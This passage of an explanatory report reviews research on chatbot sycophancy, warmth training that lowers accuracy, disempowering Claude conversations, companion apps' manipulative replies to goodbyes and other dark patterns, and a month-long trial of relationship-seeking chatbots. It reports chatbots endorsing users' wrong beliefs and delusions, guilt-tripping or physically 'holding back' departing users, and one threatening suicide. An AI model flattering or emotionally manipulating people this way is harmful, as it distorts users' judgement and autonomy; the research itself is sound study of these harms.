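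The forum posts are weaker evidence of flattery than the 51% average suggests. The researchers kept only posts where the community had found the poster at fault, so a model could err only by siding with the poster, and one that chose verdicts at random would have cleared half of the posters. The average could therefore reflect poor moral judgement as much as flattery. The advice requests don't have this problem, and they show the same tendency.

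Newer models did not clearly do better. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both approved in about 91% of the replies to advice requests that took a position. On the harmful statements, GPT-5's approval rate was 57%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, but GPT-5 took a clear position on only 8% of them. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the scores describe models that are now more than a year old and do not show whether later models flatter people less.

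### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum in which the community had found the poster at fault. Each read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the community. In the other, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

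Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how much the flattering reply changed these ratings on seven-point scales, with the relative change in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
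| Written dilemma, with a reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it came from a single short conversation. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had not been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had.

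One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. In the live chat, fewer than one in ten of them invited the user to consider that person's point of view. If the woman with the tense email never hears that her colleague might have been embarrassed too, she has less reason to apologise to him.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Training on these ratings would favour the model that left people less willing to make peace.

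The paper's title says that flattery "promotes dependence", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The experiments measured whether people said they would come back, and the retired man who enjoys his evening chats would say that too. Nobody followed the participants to see whether any of them came to need the chatbot or gave up other company for it.

### Why tone and labels did not help

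A colder style may not reduce the influence of flattery. The experiment that varied tone kept the verdict the same and changed only whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine. This made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference to these judgements either, although they trusted it less and thought it was lower in quality than when they believed a human had written it. Similarly, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that warning labels change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence.

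Flattery is also hard to recognise when it sounds like analysis. Stanford (2026) reports that participants rated the flattering and the critical AI as equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a desire to understand the relationship beyond money. In the experiment that varied the stated author, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

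Someone who knows that a friend always takes her side can discount his opinion. She is less likely to discount the opinion of a chatbot she considers a neutral outsider, even if it agrees with her just as often.

### Objections to the comparison

Meng (2026), a life scientist at Peking University, responded to the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments show flattery changing people's intentions, and called the flattery a predictable result of training on user preferences. But Meng questioned the human baseline, writing that highly rated online comments may not capture real social life and that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that a less flattering chatbot might also seem less empathic and be less pleasant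 to use.

Meng is surely right about the baseline. A friend who hears about the quarrel on the way home will probably take the woman's side, at least until she calms down. Strangers on Reddit have no friendship to protect, and the forum rewards blunt verdicts.

In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agreed that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen disinterested judges because many users expect neutrality from an AI, and they got similar results when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit voters. They said it is still unknown whether chatbots flatter people more than close friends do. But a friend who takes someone's side in a quarrel will still be around a month later, when the quarrel has become awkward for everyone, and may have changed his mind by then.

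The experiments' lack of a neutral condition is a more serious limit on what they can tell us about harm. Participants received replies that either approved of what they had done or condemned it, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval.

It is also unclear who was right in the live-chat conflicts. The researchers asked for ambiguous ones, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, and nobody independently judged the participants' cases. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical model misled them. The live chat does show that people's view of their own conduct moves with the chatbot's verdict, whether favourable or critical. The written dilemmas are better evidence that flattery makes judgement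 worse, because the community had at least found the writer at fault.

The social psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study. Perry told Scientific American that the more people work with a chatbot, the more of these subtle flattering remarks they see, and that the remarks make them feel good. The experiments could not test whether flattery builds up this way, because each participant had only one conversation.

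### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

Training a model to sound warm can also change the content of its answers, so warmth may do harm even if a warm tone does not add to the effect of flattery.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, one each of Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o. They then tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

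The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the extra errors were a large relative increase where the models had been most reliable.

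The gap grew when the user seemed to need comfort. When users mentioned being sad as they asked a question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated a wrong belief, the difference was 11 points. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

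The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their answers were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after allowing for length. The most telling check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the gap, not the extra training. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

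The result is compatible with the tone experiment by Cheng's team, who kept the verdict fixed and found that changing only the style made no difference to people's judgement. In the training experiment, the researchers tried to change only the style, but the content changed too. Human writing is a plausible source of this link, since people who want to be kind often soften the truth, and a model trained on their words may learn both habits together.

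Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less accurate. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, which might reward warmth and accuracy together, and a good therapist can be both warm and accurate. The finding matters most for smaller companies that build a companion by giving an existing model a friendly style, which is close to what the researchers did. These companies would probably not detect the problem with standard tests, since the warm models passed them.

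### What happens in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often flattery misleads people in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation may lead someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

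To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small Claude model set aside clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each form of disempowerment. It also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely: the user's attachment to the AI, reliance on it, treatment of it as an authority, and vulnerability. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human reader's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

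A transcript rarely shows what a person goes on to believe or do, so the main figures describe potential for harm. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two forms were rarer. At a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

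When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was flattery, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically a user sought confirmation of a suspicion, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user built on the answer. In some severe cases Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. In others it judged people it had never heard from, telling users that a partner was toxic or narcissistic.

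A smaller number of conversations showed direct signs of harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and often acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted. Some later said, "It wasn't me." These figures probably understate the harm, because people who regret a message may never return to the chatbot to say so.

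According to The Decoder, severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 300 for vulnerability. The potential for disempowerment was generally higher in conversations with attachment or reliance, and it rose with their severity. Attachment and a tendency to treat Claude as an authority were the two circumstances most strongly linked to signs that harm had actually happened. People with moderate or severe attachment most often used Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic partnerships were also common. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed, but most came from people who still had some.

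Attachment may make people easier to mislead, but there are other possible explanations for the link. The same model rated both from the same transcript, and a long, emotional conversation could push up both ratings. People may also grow attached to a chatbot because it confirms what they believe. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow anyone over time, so they could not tell which came first.

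They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, even within the most affected subjects. The cause is uncertain because newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, and a greater willingness to confide in Claude would each produce this trend.

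Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings fell below average only when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement and showed signs of regret. A thumbs-up can therefore count in favour of an answer that misled the user, if the user rates it before finding out.

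The researchers then tested whether preference training would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and chose among the answers using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing this way did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This effect is milder than the jump from 50% to 98% in the idealised example, where the scores consistently favoured one answer. But it means that training on those scores would do little to remove disempowering answers from a model that already gives them.

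## Design features that keep people talking

Ratings show a company whether people liked an answer, but its income depends on whether they stay and come back. Flattery can encourage both, and an app can also reward daily visits, make its characters act hurt when the user leaves, or message someone who hasn't opened it for a few days.

### How longer use pays

Whether a provider benefits from longer conversations depends on how it makes money. An app with advertisements can show more of them in a longer session, and an app that sells virtual clothes or extra features has more chances to offer them. A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same fee however long the user talks, but pays for the computing power behind every reply. Long sessions help that company only if they make people less likely to cancel.

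A company earns much more if its subscribers cancel later. If a fifth of subscribers to a $10-a-month service cancel each month, the average subscriber stays five months and pays $50. If a tenth cancel, the average subscriber stays ten months and pays $100.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of video games yet lose a large share of their customers over time. Both can be true because the session figures cover only people who still use the app. If 1,000 people install an app, 950 stop using it within three months, and the other 50 talk to it for an hour and a half a day, its sessions look long even though it has lost 95% of its customers. A company in that position has good reason to study the moment when people leave.

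### How apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye before they close a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in the other two sets. In the longest conversations, the share was more than half. As De Freitas explains in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, a goodbye is a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on it.

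The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The users were simulated, although the paper's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, each time with a new account or a fresh conversation. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

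The manipulative replies used six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, the character implied that leaving would hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). About 20% pressed the user with a question, such as "Why? Are you going somewhere?", and 16% offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the character had supposedly just taken. In 13%, the character described physically holding the user back, for instance by grabbing her arm. In 3%, the character carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

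PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. Both averages count each app equally, however many people use it, so neither measures how often real users get such replies.

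Some of these replies are also fairly innocent. Many hosts say "You're leaving already?" to a departing guest, and few people would call that manipulation. Even without the replies that used this tactic, about a quarter of the goodbyes on those five apps would still have received a manipulative answer.

### What the messages do to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested the messages in three experiments with about 3,450 US adults (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. They then saw a notice that their required time was over and picked one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages that the researchers had taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

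In another of the experiments, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
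| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The study's best-known finding is that these messages increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. This is the relative increase in messages for the "one more thing" reply, and it is large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the reply added only three to four messages and about 80 seconds, but an app can use it every evening.

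The set-up makes it hard to say how large the effect would be in ordinary use. The researchers decided when the session ended, so participants may have had nowhere else to be. A user who had to leave would find the message easier to ignore, while one who had talked to the same character for a year might find it harder.

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt, and checked which feelings statistically accounted for the extra conversation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five messages, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry people sent a quick protest ("Are you threatening me?") and left. Feeling guilty or entertained explained none of the extra conversation.

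The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the "one more thing" reply. The reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so people don't have to be attached to a chatbot for it to delay them.

Politeness also seems to have kept people talking, though the questionnaire did not ask about it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the manipulative reply. In these, 43% of people answered politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One participant, after Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

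The needier and more forceful messages could lose a company customers, because people who read them were more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and carried no detectable penalty. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation, though participants in his own experiment did rate the reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. They just didn't hold it against the app. The neutral reply was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put people off and hidden a small penalty. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would have reason to drop the needy and forceful messages and keep those that make people curious.

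### One goodbye, step by step

Suppose the woman with the tense email has been talking to a companion app about her colleague. At 11:40 p.m. she types "I'm going to head off now" because she wants to sleep. The app replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

The message begins with "Oh, okay", so she has nothing to object to. The rest makes her aware of something she doesn't know and could find out with one short question. Closing the app now would also feel like walking out while somebody was mid-sentence. She types "Sure, what is it?"

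When a user says goodnight and a chatbot replies that it has "one more thing" to tell her, the remark may not exist until she asks to hear it, because a language model composes each reply only when it is needed. The reply might be a compliment on how she handled a quarrel, followed by a question about tomorrow. She then has to acknowledge the compliment, answer the question and say goodbye again, so she stays up without ever having decided that she would rather talk than sleep.

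### Beyond the goodbye

Designers call this a dark pattern, a design that gets users to do what serves the provider against their own intention or interest. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games and other products and that could also apply to chatbots. It sorts them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging engagement at the expense of users' autonomy, faking a social or emotional connection, and pressing users to spend money.

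The list describes risks but doesn't measure how common they are. Joshi and colleagues knew of no chatbot that used some of the patterns, such as making users pay to avoid losing what they already have. But they found several of the other patterns in general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT sometimes ended an answer with a teaser, offering to reveal something more if the user wanted to hear it. Even its reminder to take a break had a large black button labelled "Keep chatting", while the option to stop was a line of small text that read "This was helpful".

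Some of the labels go too far. Joshi and colleagues label one ChatGPT reply "Safety Blackmail" because it offered to interpret a user's lab results if the user shared them. But ChatGPT needed to see the results to interpret them, and it suggested leaving out the user's name. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companion-like behaviour in language models, has a more useful standard. It tests whether a reply tries to keep the user engaged beyond answering the question or clarifying what the user needs. The teaser would clearly count, and the offer to interpret the lab results probably would not.

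#### Characters that need looking after

The Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996, had a small creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. In an archive recording that Karpas used, Sherry Turkle said such objects push our "evolutionary buttons" because people are built to respond to anything that seems to need care.

A chatbot can tell users that it needs them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a woman whose AI partner asked her every morning whether she really loved him and would not accept her answer when she said yes. Another participant told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself asking what was worrying it.

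HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a later paper in which De Freitas argues that users can come to feel responsible for a companion's feelings, and that this makes it harder to leave. His team's experiment found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but its participants had met Jessie only fifteen minutes earlier. The interviewees had been with their companions for months, and some felt obliged to look after them. There were only 16 interviewees, too few to show how common this is.

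#### Messages, streaks and levels

Some apps also contact users who have not opened them. One woman in the interviews used Character.AI and also had a human boyfriend. When she visited him, she got notifications from the AI character asking why she was with a person and not with it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that the apps fostered attachment partly by sending concerned messages when the user had been away.

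People who log in to Replika on consecutive days earn rewards they can spend on their companion's clothes, furniture or personality. Three of the apps studied in *Playing Games with My Heart* assign levels to the relationship, and one of them, Paradot, awards "relationship points". The paper argues that this contradicts the claim that such apps help people practise realistic social interaction. This seems right, since friends don't keep a visible score. Joshi and colleagues, however, think game-like features can be acceptable if users understand their purpose and can turn them off.

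#### Romance behind a paywall

Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint against Replika that described a companion sending a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried to open one, the companion said perhaps they would upgrade to the paid version together someday. *Playing Games with My Heart* reports that Replika also puts the companion's picture behind its subscription screens and has the companion express pleasure when the user buys things for it.

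Some customers, including one man in the interviews, want sexual content and are happy to pay for it. Others complained that their companions steered every topic towards sex. The way the app sells this content is a problem even for willing customers, because the sales offer comes from the character they are fond of, and turning down the upgrade can feel like rejecting the companion.

#### Drawing out personal details

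Chatbots mostly get personal information by asking for it, and compulsion seems rarer. The closest case to compulsion in the taxonomy is that of a researcher who lost two years of work when he switched off ChatGPT's permission to use his data, which deleted his history.

Companion apps may ask more questions than other chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how three chatbots respond to people who disclose distress. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while GPT-4.1 was about 30 percentage points more likely to offer practical help. Follow-up questions can be good support, but the answers also give the company more information about the user. In a test by Joshi and colleagues, Meta's assistant promised to keep a secret and added, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". However, staff at chatbot companies may read conversations for safety or research.

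It is less clear how much lasting harm these features do. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of disengaging among the design risks of chatbots, but notes that there is little evidence so far of a causal link to emotional harm across the population.

### Whether companies intend it

Companies build streak counters, relationship levels and subscription screens deliberately, whatever their designers hope to achieve. A sentence such as "Please don't leave" is harder to trace to a deliberate decision, because a language model can produce it without anyone at the company having written or asked for it.

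A company could instruct the model to discourage people from leaving. It could also get the same behaviour by accident if it trains on engagement or keeps whichever version of the product people use longest. Suppose an app has a million conversations a day and 12% of them include a goodbye. If a new version answers each goodbye with a curiosity hook, and the hook adds 82 seconds as it did in the experiment, people will spend about 2,700 more hours a day on the app. The new version would win a comparison based on time spent, even if nobody on the staff knew how it responded to goodbyes.

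Imitation is another possible source of these protests. People object when someone leaves, in novels and in life, and a model trained on their writing will do the same when it plays a clingy character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues chose from the popular characters shown on screen, some of which may have been designed as possessive lovers. When one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* wanted to end a relationship with a Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had created that character and based it on a mentally ill man in a book.

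Imitation doesn't excuse the company, because it chooses which characters to promote and could instruct all of them to let people leave. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a model may produce dark patterns in general without anyone intending it, but that the differences between platforms suggest design choices matter.

The differences between the six apps suggest but don't establish that a company's aims shape its product. Flourish shows that a chatbot can accept a goodbye, and De Freitas and colleagues take its contrast with the other apps as support for this view. However, the pattern among the other five doesn't closely match how they make money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet Chai's rate was less than a quarter of the rate for either of the other two, and less than half that of Replika, which had no advertisements. The apps also differ in their characters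 and probably in their language models, and six products are too few to separate these influences.

An outside audit can measure how often an app gives a certain kind of reply under fixed conditions, and whether an update changes that. This one also showed that the behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship, since it appeared after four exchanges on a new account or in a new conversation. An audit can't reveal the app's hidden instructions, what the company rewarded in training, or what its managers knew. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the behaviour arises or whether designers are aware of it. Finding out would take internal documents, such as the instructions and the records of product tests.

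Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining dark patterns from the user's perspective, whether or not anyone intended them. That makes sense for a guide to better design, because the woman loses the same amount of sleep either way. But a transcript alone isn't enough evidence to accuse a company of deliberately manipulating its customers.

WIRED asked the companies about the study for its article *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study and would welcome working with regulators. Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, and that it would look at the paper's methods and examples.

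Replika's description may be partly true. When one user told her companion that she would like to go out and talk to people instead, it agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." In the audit, Replika answered 62 of 200 goodbyes with a manipulative message. The company may not have known about these messages before the study, but keeping them now that it knows would be a choice.

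## How repeated use affects attachment and wellbeing

A message that keeps a user talking for another eighty seconds does little harm on one evening. The effect of such messages over a year depends on whether the user comes to need the conversations and whether the conversations do the user any good. A fifteen-minute experiment is too short to show this, but researchers have now followed chatbot users for a month and, in a few studies, for a year.

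### Liking and wanting

People who are emotionally dependent on a conversational AI can keep "wanting" the conversations after they stop "liking" them. In the 1990s, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation for the same pattern in drug addiction. In their theory, repeated use sensitizes the brain's system for wanting the drug but not its system for enjoying it.

A gap between liking and wanting is a warning sign because pleasure no longer explains why the person keeps coming back. The reason may still be harmless, as when people do dull physiotherapy exercises because their knee improves. Researchers therefore also need to know whether the conversations help. Kirk and colleagues measured liking, wanting and wellbeing in the same people over four weeks.

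### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk's team wanted to vary only a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour aimed at forming a bond with the user. They counted five things as relationship-seeking: humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

Written instructions such as "be warm" would have been the easy way to do this, but a user can undo them by asking for a different tone. The researchers used a steering vector instead, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a series of layers that transform them. At one of the middle layers of Meta's Llama 3.1, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's own list, h:

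h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength. The model behaves as usual at 0, strongly seeks a relationship at +1, and is formal and distant at −1.

To find v, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. At its most extreme settings, the steered model largely kept its style when simulated users asked for a new one halfway through a conversation. It shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points.

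The vector also changed how much the model flattered people. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. The trial used a narrower range, but the warm chatbots probably still agreed with people more often, which may explain some of their appeal.

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot at one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. They paid participants to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 91% of those who started reached the last session. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

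### What a month of conversations changed

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap did not change significantly |
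| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change |

The gap in appeal shrank from both sides. People slowly tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and slowly warmed to the formal ones.

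Separation distress, meaning sadness when the conversations end, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good and some sadness would be expected. The decline in feeling understood, by 1.7 points a week, is harder to dismiss, because when a friendship is going well, people usually come to understand each other better as well as miss each other more.

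People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, while a relationship-seeking style added only 2.7 points. The gap between the two subjects grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured reliance, since people who debate policy with the AI have less reason to want to discuss problems with it between sessions.

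Giving the chatbot a memory had no detectable effect on how much participants liked it or on their wellbeing, and made it seem only 3 points more like a friend. Participants did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 points when it had one and 33 when it had none. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated its memory 13 points higher, so an attentive manner may be enough to make people feel known.

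Relationship-seeking chatbots also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month with one, people rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and about 5 points higher on actually being conscious, though most still thought it was not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on the belief that AI is actually conscious.

#### The goodbye test

People may exaggerate or hide their feelings in a questionnaire, so the researchers also observed what participants chose to do. At the end of the month, the researchers announced that they would shut down the servers. Each participant could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately for the same pay.

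Forty-four per cent of participants said goodbye to the chatbot. They had reported far more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points against 36), so saying goodbye partly reflects attachment, though presumably also politeness. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots but also fairly common at the coldest setting, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was not significant.

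The paper says that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. That figure is an odds ratio (2.02), which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of likelihoods. If 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did so after one session. The two groups also joined separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed.

#### Wellbeing

Talking with a relationship-seeking chatbot improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than talking with a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. It did not lead to lasting improvements in emotional or social health, which the researchers scored by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The relationship-seeking style changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05,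 which rules out all but very small average effects. It had no significant effect on social health.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the personal conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. The personal group did no worse than the single-session group, and the policy group did slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. (The published interval, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on that estimate, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) The researchers suggest that personal conversations may take up time people could have spent on something more useful. This is plausible, but the single-session group came from a separate study, and people were not randomly assigned between the two.

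The trial is good evidence about what a relationship-seeking style adds, but much weaker evidence about whether talking with a chatbot is better than not talking with one, because it had no randomised group that went without a chatbot.

#### How much warmth

Appeal, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5. At the strongest setting, 1, people seem to have found the chatbot slightly excessive.

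Commercial models have been moving towards that peak. Kirk's team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the experimental chatbot would at a strength of 0.28, a little over halfway from ordinary Llama to the setting that produced the most attachment. Models with the same score may not affect people in the same way, and the comparison doesn't cover models released after 2025. But if similar scores do mean similar effects, companies could reach the strength at which people get most attached without building anything extreme.

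### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a small group who react badly, so the researchers also looked at how each person changed over the month. They drew one trend line for liking, based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another for wanting, based on weekly separation distress. They sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

Liking and wanting the conversations both increased for 45% of participants and both decreased for 18%. Another 14% liked the conversations more but wanted them less. The remaining 23% wanted them more but liked them less, which the researchers called a signal of "dependency formation".

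The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots, with an odds ratio of 1.28. If 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot show the pattern, that ratio implies about 25.4% with a relationship-seeking one. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who get the relationship-seeking chatbot instead. An earlier version of the paper gave this figure as one in 20. The figure was one in 11 when comparing personal conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to policy debates with a relationship-avoiding one.

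Epidemiologists call this the "number needed to harm". It does not mean that one in every 23 users became addicted, because the classification uses only the direction of each person's line. Someone whose sadness rose by half a point counts the same as someone who became distraught. The measure of wanting is a single question, which people answered four times, about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. No question covered whether they had given up time with other people, such as dinner with flatmates, to talk to the chatbot.

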